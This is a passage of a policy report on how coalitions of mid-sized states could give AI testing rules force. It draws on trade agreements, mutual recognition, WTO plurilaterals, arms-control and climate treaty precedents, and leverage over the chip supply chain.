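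DEFA's legal force is uneven. It firmly bans import duties on digital transmissions, WiredGov reports. But JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), which Japan's trade promotion agency wrote a year before the signing, found that the provisions on AI and other emerging technologies set up cooperation without binding obligations. The order of the negotiations is consistent with this finding. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada notes that members had largely settled the AI provisions by October 2025, while data flows, digital identity and payments took longer because they touched more closely on national law. The AI provisions were probably easy to agree on because they required so little.

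### Do regional trade agreements give AI rules force?

*The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, is more optimistic. It argues that rivalry between the superpowers has stalled global AI rules, while regional groups such as ASEAN are moving fast enough to "make rules stick". A summary of the article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), says that small groups with similar views can agree sooner, and that trade agreements give their rules force because a country that breaks them loses market access. The Lowy article suggests that others could use the Singapore–Australia agreement as a template and extend it from cooperation on AI to binding rules, perhaps through the CPTPP.

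The argument is sound as a proposal, but it overstates what existing agreements have achieved. The Singapore–Australia agreement shows that governments will accept binding rules on data in a trade treaty. It doesn't show that they will accept binding rules on AI, where the same governments chose cooperation. The article's strongest example of regional AI law, the EU's AI Act, did not come from a trade agreement. The EU made it using its power to legislate for its members, which ASEAN lacks.

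The article also mentions that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make deepfakes. These blocks support the idea that control over market access gives a government power over a developer, but each country acted on its own authority. A trade agreement would make it costly for one of the three governments to lift its block while the others kept theirs.

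Research on regional bodies suggests that ASEAN might not want such penalties. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analysed 327 AI policy documents from ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. It found that ASEAN relies on tools like voluntary standards, and it describes ASEAN as securing compliance through training and peer support instead of sanctions. Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* also describes a voluntary approach, which suits countries with few political or economic traits in common. Members with the weakest regulators may break a rule because they lack staff, and penalties could drive them out.

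China can also offer these countries linked benefits. An upgraded trade agreement between China and ASEAN, which also covers the digital economy, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation* (Pitlo, 2026). If Malaysia were considering a strict test for Chinese models, it would have to weigh the benefits its coalition partners offer against whatever it might lose with China.

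### Accepting each other's test results

Under *mutual recognition*, a country accepts test results from an approved laboratory in another country. If 20 countries each demanded their own $5 million test, a developer would pay $100 million to sell in all of them. With mutual recognition, it would pay $5 million. The 1958 vehicle agreement saves carmakers money in the same way, on a smaller scale.

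The saving can itself serve as a linked benefit. If Singapore's laboratory started passing models that should fail, the other members could stop accepting its certificates, and developers would then use other laboratories. This threat is more believable than the threat of a tariff because carrying it out protects the members.

Aviation regulators normally rely heavily on the approval of the country where an aircraft is built. But after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, Chinese and European authorities grounded the plane before the American regulator did. The European agency then ran its own review and let the plane return two months after the United States had. The agency already had reason to protect European passengers, so no one had to persuade it to punish anyone.

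Withdrawing recognition of a state's testing laboratories works only against states that have them. It would not deter a member that had no laboratory and failed to keep untested models out. Mutual recognition also encourages developers to choose the most lenient laboratory, so members would need both a common pass mark and the right to inspect each other's laboratories.

Existing digital agreements don't go nearly this far. *Chapter 12 Digital Trade*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), recognises that testing and certification can lower costs and calls for each party to take part in international standards bodies "where appropriate". Such participation may help produce a common AI test one day, but the chapter does not oblige anyone to accept the result.

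### Making a voluntary standard compulsory

A coalition can cite an existing standard in its treaty and require companies to follow it, rather than write out all the technical details itself. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Following it is voluntary, but one sentence in a treaty or national law could make it a legal duty.

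Shipping has used linked agreements for decades. In 1993, the International Maritime Organization adopted a safety management code as a recommendation. Governments then amended the main treaty on safety at sea to require compliance with the code, which became compulsory in July 1998 for passenger ships, oil tankers and several other types. A ship without the right certificate now risks detention in port, so the treaty also ties the code to market access.

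The same treaty has a quick method for updating technical rules. An amendment normally takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. An AI treaty would need something like this, because a test for dangerous abilities could be out of date before 20 parliaments had ratified a new version.

Updating a standard quickly gives more power to whoever writes it. If the treaty cites one fixed edition, governments know what they have accepted, but the edition becomes outdated. Citing the latest edition instead lets a standards committee change the parties' legal duties. American and Chinese experts sit on the international committee for AI standards, and the American standards institute runs its secretariat. A coalition that automatically adopted the committee's new editions would give the leading producers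 influence over a treaty they had refused to join. It could avoid this by having its own members approve each new edition.

### Agreements among some members of the WTO

WTO members have made plurilateral agreements that differ in who receives the benefits. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, participants abolished tariffs on products such as computers and semiconductors. They extended the cuts to every WTO member, including those that had promised nothing. To limit free-riding, they agreed that the cuts would start only once participants accounted for about 90 per cent of world trade in those products, which happened in 1997.

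A 90 per cent threshold suits a deal that the main producers want. For frontier AI services, it would give the United States a veto, because the other states together could not reach 90 per cent.

The Agreement on Government Procurement reserves its benefits for its parties, which open some of their public contracts to each other's companies. It can exclude other states because WTO rules on goods and services largely exempt government purchasing. A coalition could likewise open public AI contracts only to companies from states that enforce the test. But the United States is a party to the procurement agreement, so the EU or Japan could not simply shut American companies out of the contracts the agreement covers. They could more safely require every bidder to pass the test.

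The WTO's newest plurilateral agreement, on electronic commerce, shows how outsiders can obstruct a group that wants to go ahead. Adding the agreement to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus among all members, including those that will never join. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) records that participants asked to add it in February and December 2025 and failed both times. India and South Africa have led the opposition to such agreements, arguing that they undermine decision-making by consensus. Developing countries also lose bargaining power if richer members can make rules without them.

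At a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, 66 WTO members with about 70 per cent of world trade adopted a plan to bring the E-Commerce Agreement into force outside the WTO rulebook, according to eTrade for all's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). Jane Kelsey, a law professor quoted by the Third World Network, said the participants had made a "total mockery" of their claim to defend the multilateral system. China was among the governments that requested the declaration, but the United States was not.

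The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each member, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. The participants are still trying to bring it into the WTO's rulebook.

Keeping the electronic-commerce agreement outside the WTO weakens its link to trade. The interim text uses the WTO's dispute procedure, with arbitration in place of the missing Appellate Body, but it replaces the procedure's general references to WTO agreements with references to the electronic-commerce agreement alone. In an ordinary WTO dispute, a winner can sometimes retaliate under a different agreement, as Antigua was entitled to do. A winner under the interim text could apparently withdraw only digital-trade benefits. Any party can also leave on 60 days' notice.

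The new agreement does give its parties one benefit, a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions between them, with no expiry date. The ban became more valuable just as they adopted the plan. WTO members had refrained from charging such duties for 28 years, but they failed to renew that promise at Yaoundé, as Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) reports. A country outside the agreement no longer has the same assurance, although the most-favoured-nation rule may still stop a party from taxing only that country's downloads.

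The agreement has no article on AI. Its parties could propose one when they review the agreement, which they must do within two years of its entry into force. But amendments require consensus, so if China joins, it could block a strict rule on frontier models. A coalition that wanted such a rule without China's consent would need a separate treaty.

### Connecting the EU and the Trans-Pacific partnership

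The largest trade link under discussion among mid-sized states is between the EU and the CPTPP. The two groups held their first dialogue in Australia in late 2025, and at Yaoundé they issued a joint declaration calling for urgent and deep reform of the WTO. Emerson proposes that they also adopt common positions on trade. Even discussing joint retaliation against aggressive American or Chinese policies, Emerson suggests, could restrain the United States and China. Together, the two groups account for 30 per cent of world trade and more than half of American trade.

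A group of that size could make a linked AI rule much more costly to break than DEPA can. However, the EU already has free trade agreements with every CPTPP member except Malaysia and Brunei, and was negotiating with those two in May 2026. Most of the states involved would therefore, like Chile, already have their trade benefits, so the two groups would have to offer something new to reward them for accepting an AI rule. For instance, they could let a Japanese manufacturer count European parts as Japanese when it claims a lower tariff in Canada.

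Other proposals would update the CPTPP itself. *Updating the CPTPP Digital Economy Measures* (Ciuriak, 2025) takes as its starting point the growth of the digital economy and advances in AI since governments wrote Chapter 14. An updated chapter could replace promises to cooperate on AI with a duty to test, and make that duty subject to the CPTPP's dispute procedure. All members would have to agree, including those that now prefer voluntary guidelines.

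Agreements that other countries want to join also give their members some influence over the terms of entry. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry lists eight applicants to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) as of September 2026, including Canada, Ukraine and China. DEPA's five members could make its AI clause binding before they admit China, which would then have to accept the clause to join. China might well withdraw its application, since DEPA offers no tariff cuts in return. The United States has not applied.

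## What have treaties achieved when the main producers or users stayed out?

A coalition with no trade benefits to withdraw can still write a rule and hope that outsiders follow it. Mid-sized states have done this with anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. None of the resulting treaties imposes a tariff or embargo on countries that stay out. Their supporters relied mostly on stigma. If enough people come to see a weapon as shameful, a government that uses it loses support at home and among its allies.

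### How the landmine ban left the consensus forum

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or comes near it, sometimes decades after the war ends. In the mid-1990s, governments discussed these mines under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions needed every state's agreement. The states that used mines most would not accept a ban, so the talks produced only modest new limits, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts.

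In October 1996, Canada hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria drafted a text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. A two-thirds majority could settle disputed points, so no single state could block the treaty. The United States asked for more time to replace its mines in South Korea and for an exemption for the small mines that protect its anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

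In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It needed 40 ratifications and took effect in March 1999. Those ratifications could come from any 40 states, whereas the Montreal Protocol had also required that the ratifying states account for a set share of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The absence of the United States, Russia and China therefore could not delay the mine ban.

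### What changed after the ban

Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, says that 94 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines by late 2025. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. The report lists 12 countries outside the treaty that still make them or have not ruled out doing so, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making them. Some parties broke the treaty's rules. Greece was due to destroy its stockpile by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but both still had mines in 2025.

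Open trade in the mines nearly stopped, although Iran recently advertised some for export. By Global Rift's figures, the number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) gives the latest count as at least 65 states and other areas with confirmed or suspected contamination.

The casualty figures are less encouraging. Recorded deaths and injuries from landmines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The total has since risen, reaching 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 1,891 of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. A treaty among governments also has little direct effect on armed groups, whose homemade mines caused more casualties in 2024 than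 any other type of device.

The United States refused to sign the Mine Ban Treaty but followed most of it, which makes it the best evidence of the ban's influence on outsiders. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that for many years the country made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money than any other country to clear them. It transferred none until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine.

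But part of this restraint began before the treaty. The United States last used anti-personnel mines widely in the Gulf War of 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992. In 2014, the Obama administration stopped production and limited use to the Korean peninsula. Trump lifted the limits in 2020, Biden restored most of them in 2022, and Trump's defence secretary removed them again in December 2025. The convention's influence on American policy has evidently depended on who was president.

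The December 2025 memo still keeps some limits. The US Department of War (2025) will use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that disables them. It says some of its limits go further than the law requires, citing the amended mines protocol of 1996, which came out of the consensus talks that campaigners had given up on. The United States accepted that protocol's modest rule, which has so far constrained it more durably than the strict rule it rejected.

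Political scientists disagree about how much credit the ban deserves. Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that it changed what even non-parties regard as acceptable, and that they have felt a need to justify their mines ever since. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), a general study of treaties by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, is more sceptical, arguing that states often comply because treaties ask for little beyond what they would have done anyway. Many of the first states to join the Ottawa Convention faced no likely invasion and had little use for mines. The destruction of 55 million mines is a substantial result, but it is weak evidence of what states will give up when they feel threatened.

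### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets. Some fail to explode on landing and then act like mines. When consensus talks failed to produce a mandate for a ban in 2006, Norway copied the Canadian method. It brought together 46 willing governments in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The treaty needed 30 ratifications and took effect in August 2010, again without the United States, Russia or China.

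The ban on cluster munitions required more of some members, because Britain, France, Germany and Japan all had stockpiles. By the end of 2023, the parties had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. The negotiators made joining easier for NATO members by letting them fight alongside allies that still use the weapon. Without that compromise, the United States would have had trouble operating with those members, which might have pushed it towards the treaty.

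American forces last used cluster munitions in a 2009 strike in Yemen, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026), but the government kept its stockpile and its right to use them. A 2008 policy would have ended, by 2019, the use of types that leave more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded, but the first Trump administration postponed that ban indefinitely in 2017.

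Stigma had a clearer effect on Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, which announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. The company blamed falling orders and the political climate. By then, several treaty members had forbidden their banks and pension funds to invest in producers, so Textron risked losing investors as well as customers.

The war in Ukraine showed how much this pressure depends on circumstances. Russia used cluster munitions widely from the first days of its full-scale invasion in 2022, and Ukraine used them too. Researchers recorded 1,172 casualties from these weapons worldwide that year, most of them in Ukraine. In July 2023, the United States began sending Ukraine cluster shells because other ammunition was running short. Britain, Canada and Spain, which belong to the treaty, restated their opposition but imposed no penalty on the United States.

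### The nuclear weapons ban

Supporters of a nuclear ban took their proposal to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. The nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The treaty took effect in January 2021, after 50 ratifications. It now has more than 70 parties, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

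Nearly all the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so they gave up almost nothing new by joining. American allies would have given up much more, because the ban also forbids members to host another country's nuclear weapons or to encourage anyone to use nuclear weapons on their behalf.

The ban has had no visible effect on arsenals. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that the world had about 14,900 nuclear warheads at the start of 2017 and about 12,200 at the start of 2025. Most of that fall came from the United States and Russia, which were still dismantling Cold War warheads. China's arsenal grew over the same period from about 270 warheads to about 600.

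In 2020, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and urged them to withdraw. It probably thought the treaty could do some harm, but its objection is not evidence that it complied with the treaty. Washington may have objected mainly to the strain on its alliances.

### Why six withdrawals followed Russia's invasion

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its government argued that it needed every available means of defence against Russia, which uses the weapon and has never accepted the ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. Three other states, including Lebanon, joined recently, and the convention now has 162 parties.

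Each of the five border states linked its decision to Russia's war against Ukraine. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) explains the military reasoning. In 2023, dense Russian minefields played a large part in stopping Ukraine's counter-offensive by slowing the attackers and pushing them into places where artillery could hit them. The Baltic states are building a fortified belt up to 50 kilometres deep and would lay anti-personnel mines there only if fighting began.

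The treaty's exit clause also gave them a reason to leave early. A party can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to keep states bound during wars, when the rule matters most. Suppose that having mines during an invasion would be worth 100 to a country, and that the damage to its reputation from leaving the treaty would be equivalent to a loss of 3. If it could leave on the day of the attack, it might as well wait. Since it can't, it does better to leave now if it thinks the chance of invasion is above 3 per cent. The time needed to buy mines is another reason to leave early.

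Ukraine had not left the convention before the war and could not withdraw during it, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine argued that nobody could have foreseen its circumstances when it joined, but Delval and Rogers find that argument hard to sustain, because the whole purpose of the ban is to restrain the use of mines in war.

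The remaining parties could do very little about the withdrawals, and no member lost a trade preference or a contract by leaving. At their December 2025 meeting, the parties expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered that wording too weak.

States that destroyed their mines under the Mine Ban Treaty can rebuild their stockpiles, though it will take effort. Finland finished destroying its one million mines in 2015, and Poland had destroyed more than a million by 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Overton's *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026) reports that Finland now plans to acquire a million again. Lithuania and Poland also plan to start producing mines.

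A threat from a neighbour that a treaty does not bind does not always drive a member out. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties, though its border is much shorter than Finland's and it hosted the negotiations that produced the Ottawa text. The withdrawals show that the parties had nothing to offer a member whose situation had changed. The Ottawa treaty could not restrain Russia, and it gave Finland no other means of defence in place of its mines.

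### Kyoto and the price of a threshold

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also had no penalties for outsiders, but it covered whole economies instead of a single weapon. It required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

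The United States had 36.1 per cent of those emissions, and President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001. Russia had another 17.4 per cent. Without both countries, the rest could reach only 46.5 per cent even if all of them ratified, so the threshold meant to ensure broad participation had given Russia a veto.

Russia used its leverage over the Kyoto Protocol to win concessions. In 2001, the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon stored in managed forests, from about 18 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its ratification of Kyoto. The two were linked in practice, although neither text mentioned the other. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the treaty took effect in February 2005. With an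 emissions threshold of 40 per cent, it would have taken effect about two years earlier, and Russia would have had much less bargaining power.

Russia also gave up almost nothing. It had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed. It could sell its unused allowance to other countries, though the United States, the largest likely buyer, had withdrawn.

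Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets, nine of them only by buying credits abroad. It is less clear how much the treaty contributed, since the Soviet collapse and the 2008 financial crisis also cut emissions. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler compared the main emitters that had targets with weighted combinations of similar countries that had none, and found very little evidence that the targets had reduced emissions.

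In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with targets cut their domestic emissions by about 7 per cent compared with what would otherwise have happened, but that some emissions leaked abroad. These countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making the goods they import, did not fall. In a later study, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that the targets had raised the carbon in imports from countries without targets by about 8 per cent. Those countries include China, which ratified Kyoto but had no target, so getting a state to join would not have stopped leakage unless the treaty also required something of it.

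The treaty could do little to a member that broke its promise, as Canada's case shows. Canada had agreed to cut its emissions by 6 per cent, but by 2010 they were well above their 1990 level. The formal penalty was to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent of it. Canada announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the treaty, left a year later, and never faced the penalty.

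### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

| Treaty | What most members gave up | What outsiders lost | Outsiders' conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | A cheap weapon that many did not need | Some reputation | The US largely followed the ban until 2024; Russia and Myanmar did not |
| Cluster munitions | Large stockpiles, in some cases | Some reputation and some investors | The US stopped using them after 2009 but supplied Ukraine from 2023 |
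| Nuclear weapons | Almost nothing new | Very little | No visible change |
| Kyoto Protocol | Costly cuts for some, nothing for Russia | Nothing; some gained industry | No clear change |

Stigma worked best where states outside a treaty could manage without the weapon. The United States had aircraft, artillery and anti-tank mines, so it could leave its anti-personnel mines in storage with little loss of military capability. It could not do the same with nuclear weapons, and it has not given them up. Both leading producers of advanced AI treat it as a source of military and economic strength, so AI is much closer to the nuclear case. Neither endorsed the February 2026 declaration on military AI, even though it was non-binding.

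Landmine campaigners also had evidence that anyone could understand. When a farmer loses a leg to a mine, the cause is obvious, and investigators can often work out who laid it. Harm from an AI model may be much harder to trace. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attack would have failed without it. The same model may also help the hospital's doctors every day, so campaigners could not easily present it as something no decent country would use.

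The wording of a coalition's rule determines how much its members give up. If mid-sized states promise only not to release untested frontier models, most of them renounce something they were not doing anyway, as the parties to the nuclear ban did. Such a treaty would be easy to join and would probably change little. If they also promise not to *use* untested models, the rule would constrain them, but it could put them in Finland's position. A government that believes a hostile neighbour is using a stronger, untested model to attack its networks will want the same model for its defence. An exit clause that prevents members from leaving during a crisis would then encourage them to leave before one.

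Companies may be easier to shame than governments. Textron stopped making cluster munitions even though it sold them to governments rather than the public. AI developers sell their models to the public and depend on investors and on scarce engineers who can work elsewhere, so a reputation for releasing dangerous models could drive away customers, investors and staff. Stigma would have less effect on a developer whose main customer is its own government, or one that nobody in its home country is allowed to criticise.

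The size of the demand matters too. Joining the landmine or nuclear treaties meant renouncing a weapon altogether. A duty to test models before release would let the leading producers keep their technology and most of their profits. In that respect it is closer to the rule on self-destructing mines, which the United States accepted, than to the mine ban, which it refused. The resemblance ends if passing the test takes months while a rival keeps releasing models, because a leading producer would then lose some of its lead. Nothing in the record of these treaties suggests that reputation alone would persuade it to accept that loss.

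## Which parts of the chip and compute supply chain do mid-sized states control?

Mid-sized states can withhold parts of the chip supply chain as well as reputation. The fastest AI chips depend on Dutch machines, German mirrors, Japanese chemicals, South Korean memory and a Taiwanese manufacturer. To use this position, a coalition needs to know which suppliers a buyer could replace, how quickly, and whether a government can order the suppliers to stop selling.

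### From silicon to data centre

A chip begins as silicon, which refiners purify, melt and grow into a large crystal. A wafer maker slices the crystal into thin discs, usually 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, lead wafer production, with smaller producers in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. The chip factory then coats each wafer with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically where light strikes it. Most photoresist comes from Japanese companies, such as JSR and Fujifilm. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned chart of the industry, puts Japan's share at 55 per cent of wafers and 70 per cent of photoresists. These figures are rough, since the chart's numbers for Taiwan and South Korea are out of date.

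Chips and the equipment around them also need small amounts of other refined minerals, which come mostly from China. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, according to the US Geological Survey, and refines about 90 per cent of rare earths, according to the International Energy Agency.

A lithography machine projects the chip's pattern onto the coated wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Chatham House notes that the Dutch company ASML is the world's only seller of EUV machines. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes a description of the process in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026). Lasers hit droplets of molten tin sixty thousand times a second, and the plasma from each explosion gives off the light. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss, ASML's only supplier of these optics, collect the light and direct it to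 the wafer. A speck of tin a nanometre across would ruin the mirrors, so the machine continuously blows hydrogen past them.

Other machines deposit thin layers of material, etch them away and check for faults. The largest makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. According to the same unsigned chart, ASML has about 19 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment and Tokyo Electron about 15 per cent. These shares understate the two companies' importance, because each machine does a different job. Tokyo Electron says it has the entire market for the machines that apply and develop photoresist for EUV, so a factory can't replace them by buying more from Lam.

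The factory usually belongs to a *foundry*, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The market research firm IDC (2026) expects TSMC's share this year to be 44 per cent of a broader market that includes chips companies make for themselves. Neither figure covers AI chips separately. TSMC's position is stronger there, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that it makes almost every leading AI chip.

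AI processors need fast memory. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 per cent of HBM revenue, and the American company Micron had 18 per cent (Jie 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). Joining the memory to the processor is called advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of this too. IDC puts TSMC's capacity target for its main packaging method at 125,000 wafers a month.

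The two remaining stages, chip design and cloud computing, are mostly American. Stanford HAI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. American companies also own most of the data centres and rent out computing power as cloud services.

| Stage | Main companies | Jurisdiction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
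| Refined minerals | Many refiners | China | Nearly all primary gallium; about 90% of refined rare earths |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | Japan | About 55% |
| Photoresists | JSR, Fujifilm and others | Japan | About 70% |
| EUV lithography | ASML, with Zeiss optics | Netherlands, Germany | 100% |
| Other production tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan | Tokyo Electron: about 15% of all chipmaking equipment |
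| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% of foundry revenue; almost all leading AI chips |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most AI processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung | South Korea | About 83% |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States | Nvidia: over 60% of installed AI compute |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | 71% of installed AI compute |

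Mid-sized states and Taiwan are strongest in the middle of the chain, while China and the United States dominate its two ends. But the table lists each company under its home country, and companies often produce elsewhere. TSMC has factories in Arizona, and Micron makes its memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) therefore counts headquarters and production separately. It divides the supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium and chip design. Swiss companies supply nine of these, but only one of them is carried out in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with four on its territory and only one linked to a Vietnamese company. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough by itself to give a government control.

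### Where the compute is, and who owns it

Researchers measure compute in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, to 17.1 million.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, using customs records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal roles in AI computing by May 2025.

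Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of Google's comes from chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, though smuggling makes any figure for China uncertain. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

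American cloud companies own many of the data centres in mid-sized states. Chatham House finds that most nations depend almost entirely on American providers for cloud computing. France has some authority over how an American company runs a data centre near Paris, because French regulators can inspect it, but the company can move its most sensitive work to Virginia.

Mid-sized states can do little about chips already running in America, but new supplies are very important because capacity is growing fast. If capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, the chips from before that year make up only about 30 per cent of the total at the end of it. A developer that received no new chips that year would have less than a third of the compute it would otherwise have expected.

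### What makes a stage a chokepoint

A high market share shows that buyers depend on a supplier today. It doesn't show how much they would lose if the supplier stopped. Three measures together give a better idea:

- **Share of supply:** how much of the product buyers would lose at once.
- **Time to replace it:** how long they would need to find or build another source, less the time they could manage on their stocks.
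- **Legal power:** whether the government can lawfully stop the exports.

Suppose a hypothetical state supplies 90 per cent of a chemical and stops exporting it. Chipmakers have four months' stock and need five months to get a substitute working, so they lose 90 per cent of one month's production. A second hypothetical state supplies only half of a certain machine, but nobody holds spares and a new manufacturer would need ten years. If that state stopped exports, buyers would lose half of their supply for that period, equivalent to 60 months of production. Neither government can make an effective threat unless it has the legal power to stop the exports.

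ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines, and replacing it would take a very long time. It delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin mass production with EUV until about 2019. A rival today would know that the method works, which ASML did not, but it would still need mirrors like those from Zeiss. China is trying to build its own machine. A halt to sales would stop new factories long before it stopped existing ones, whose machines would keep working as long as their owners could get maintenance and parts.

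The law is the weakest of the three for a coalition that wants to pressure the United States. EUV machines are on the European Union's list of *dual-use goods*, which have both civilian and military uses, so ASML needs permission to export them from the EU. The Dutch government has withheld permission for China since 2019. But a general EU licence already covers most listed goods going to close partners, including the United States. To stop a delivery to Intel in Oregon, the EU would probably have to remove the United States from that licence first, which the Netherlands cannot do alone.

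When EU governments decide whether to grant an individual export licence, they must consider their international commitments, including those under treaties they have ratified. A coalition treaty that required members to withhold chipmaking machines from non-parties would therefore give the Dutch government a clearer legal basis for refusing a licence. The ban would still have to fit one of GATT's exceptions.

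### Why 55 per cent of wafers may stop nothing

Japan has a large share of the wafer market but limited leverage over AI, because AI chips use very few of the world's wafers. IDC puts TSMC's target for its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, at 165,000 wafers a month. SEMI, the industry association, expected global capacity to be about 9.6 million wafers of the same size a month in 2026. Even if every 3-nanometre wafer were used for AI chips, that would be less than 2 per cent of the total. If Japan stopped all its wafer exports, the remaining suppliers could still meet this demand many times over, and AI companies could outbid phone and car makers. The halt would probably harm those industries more than AI, although factories would need time to approve wafers from a new supplier.

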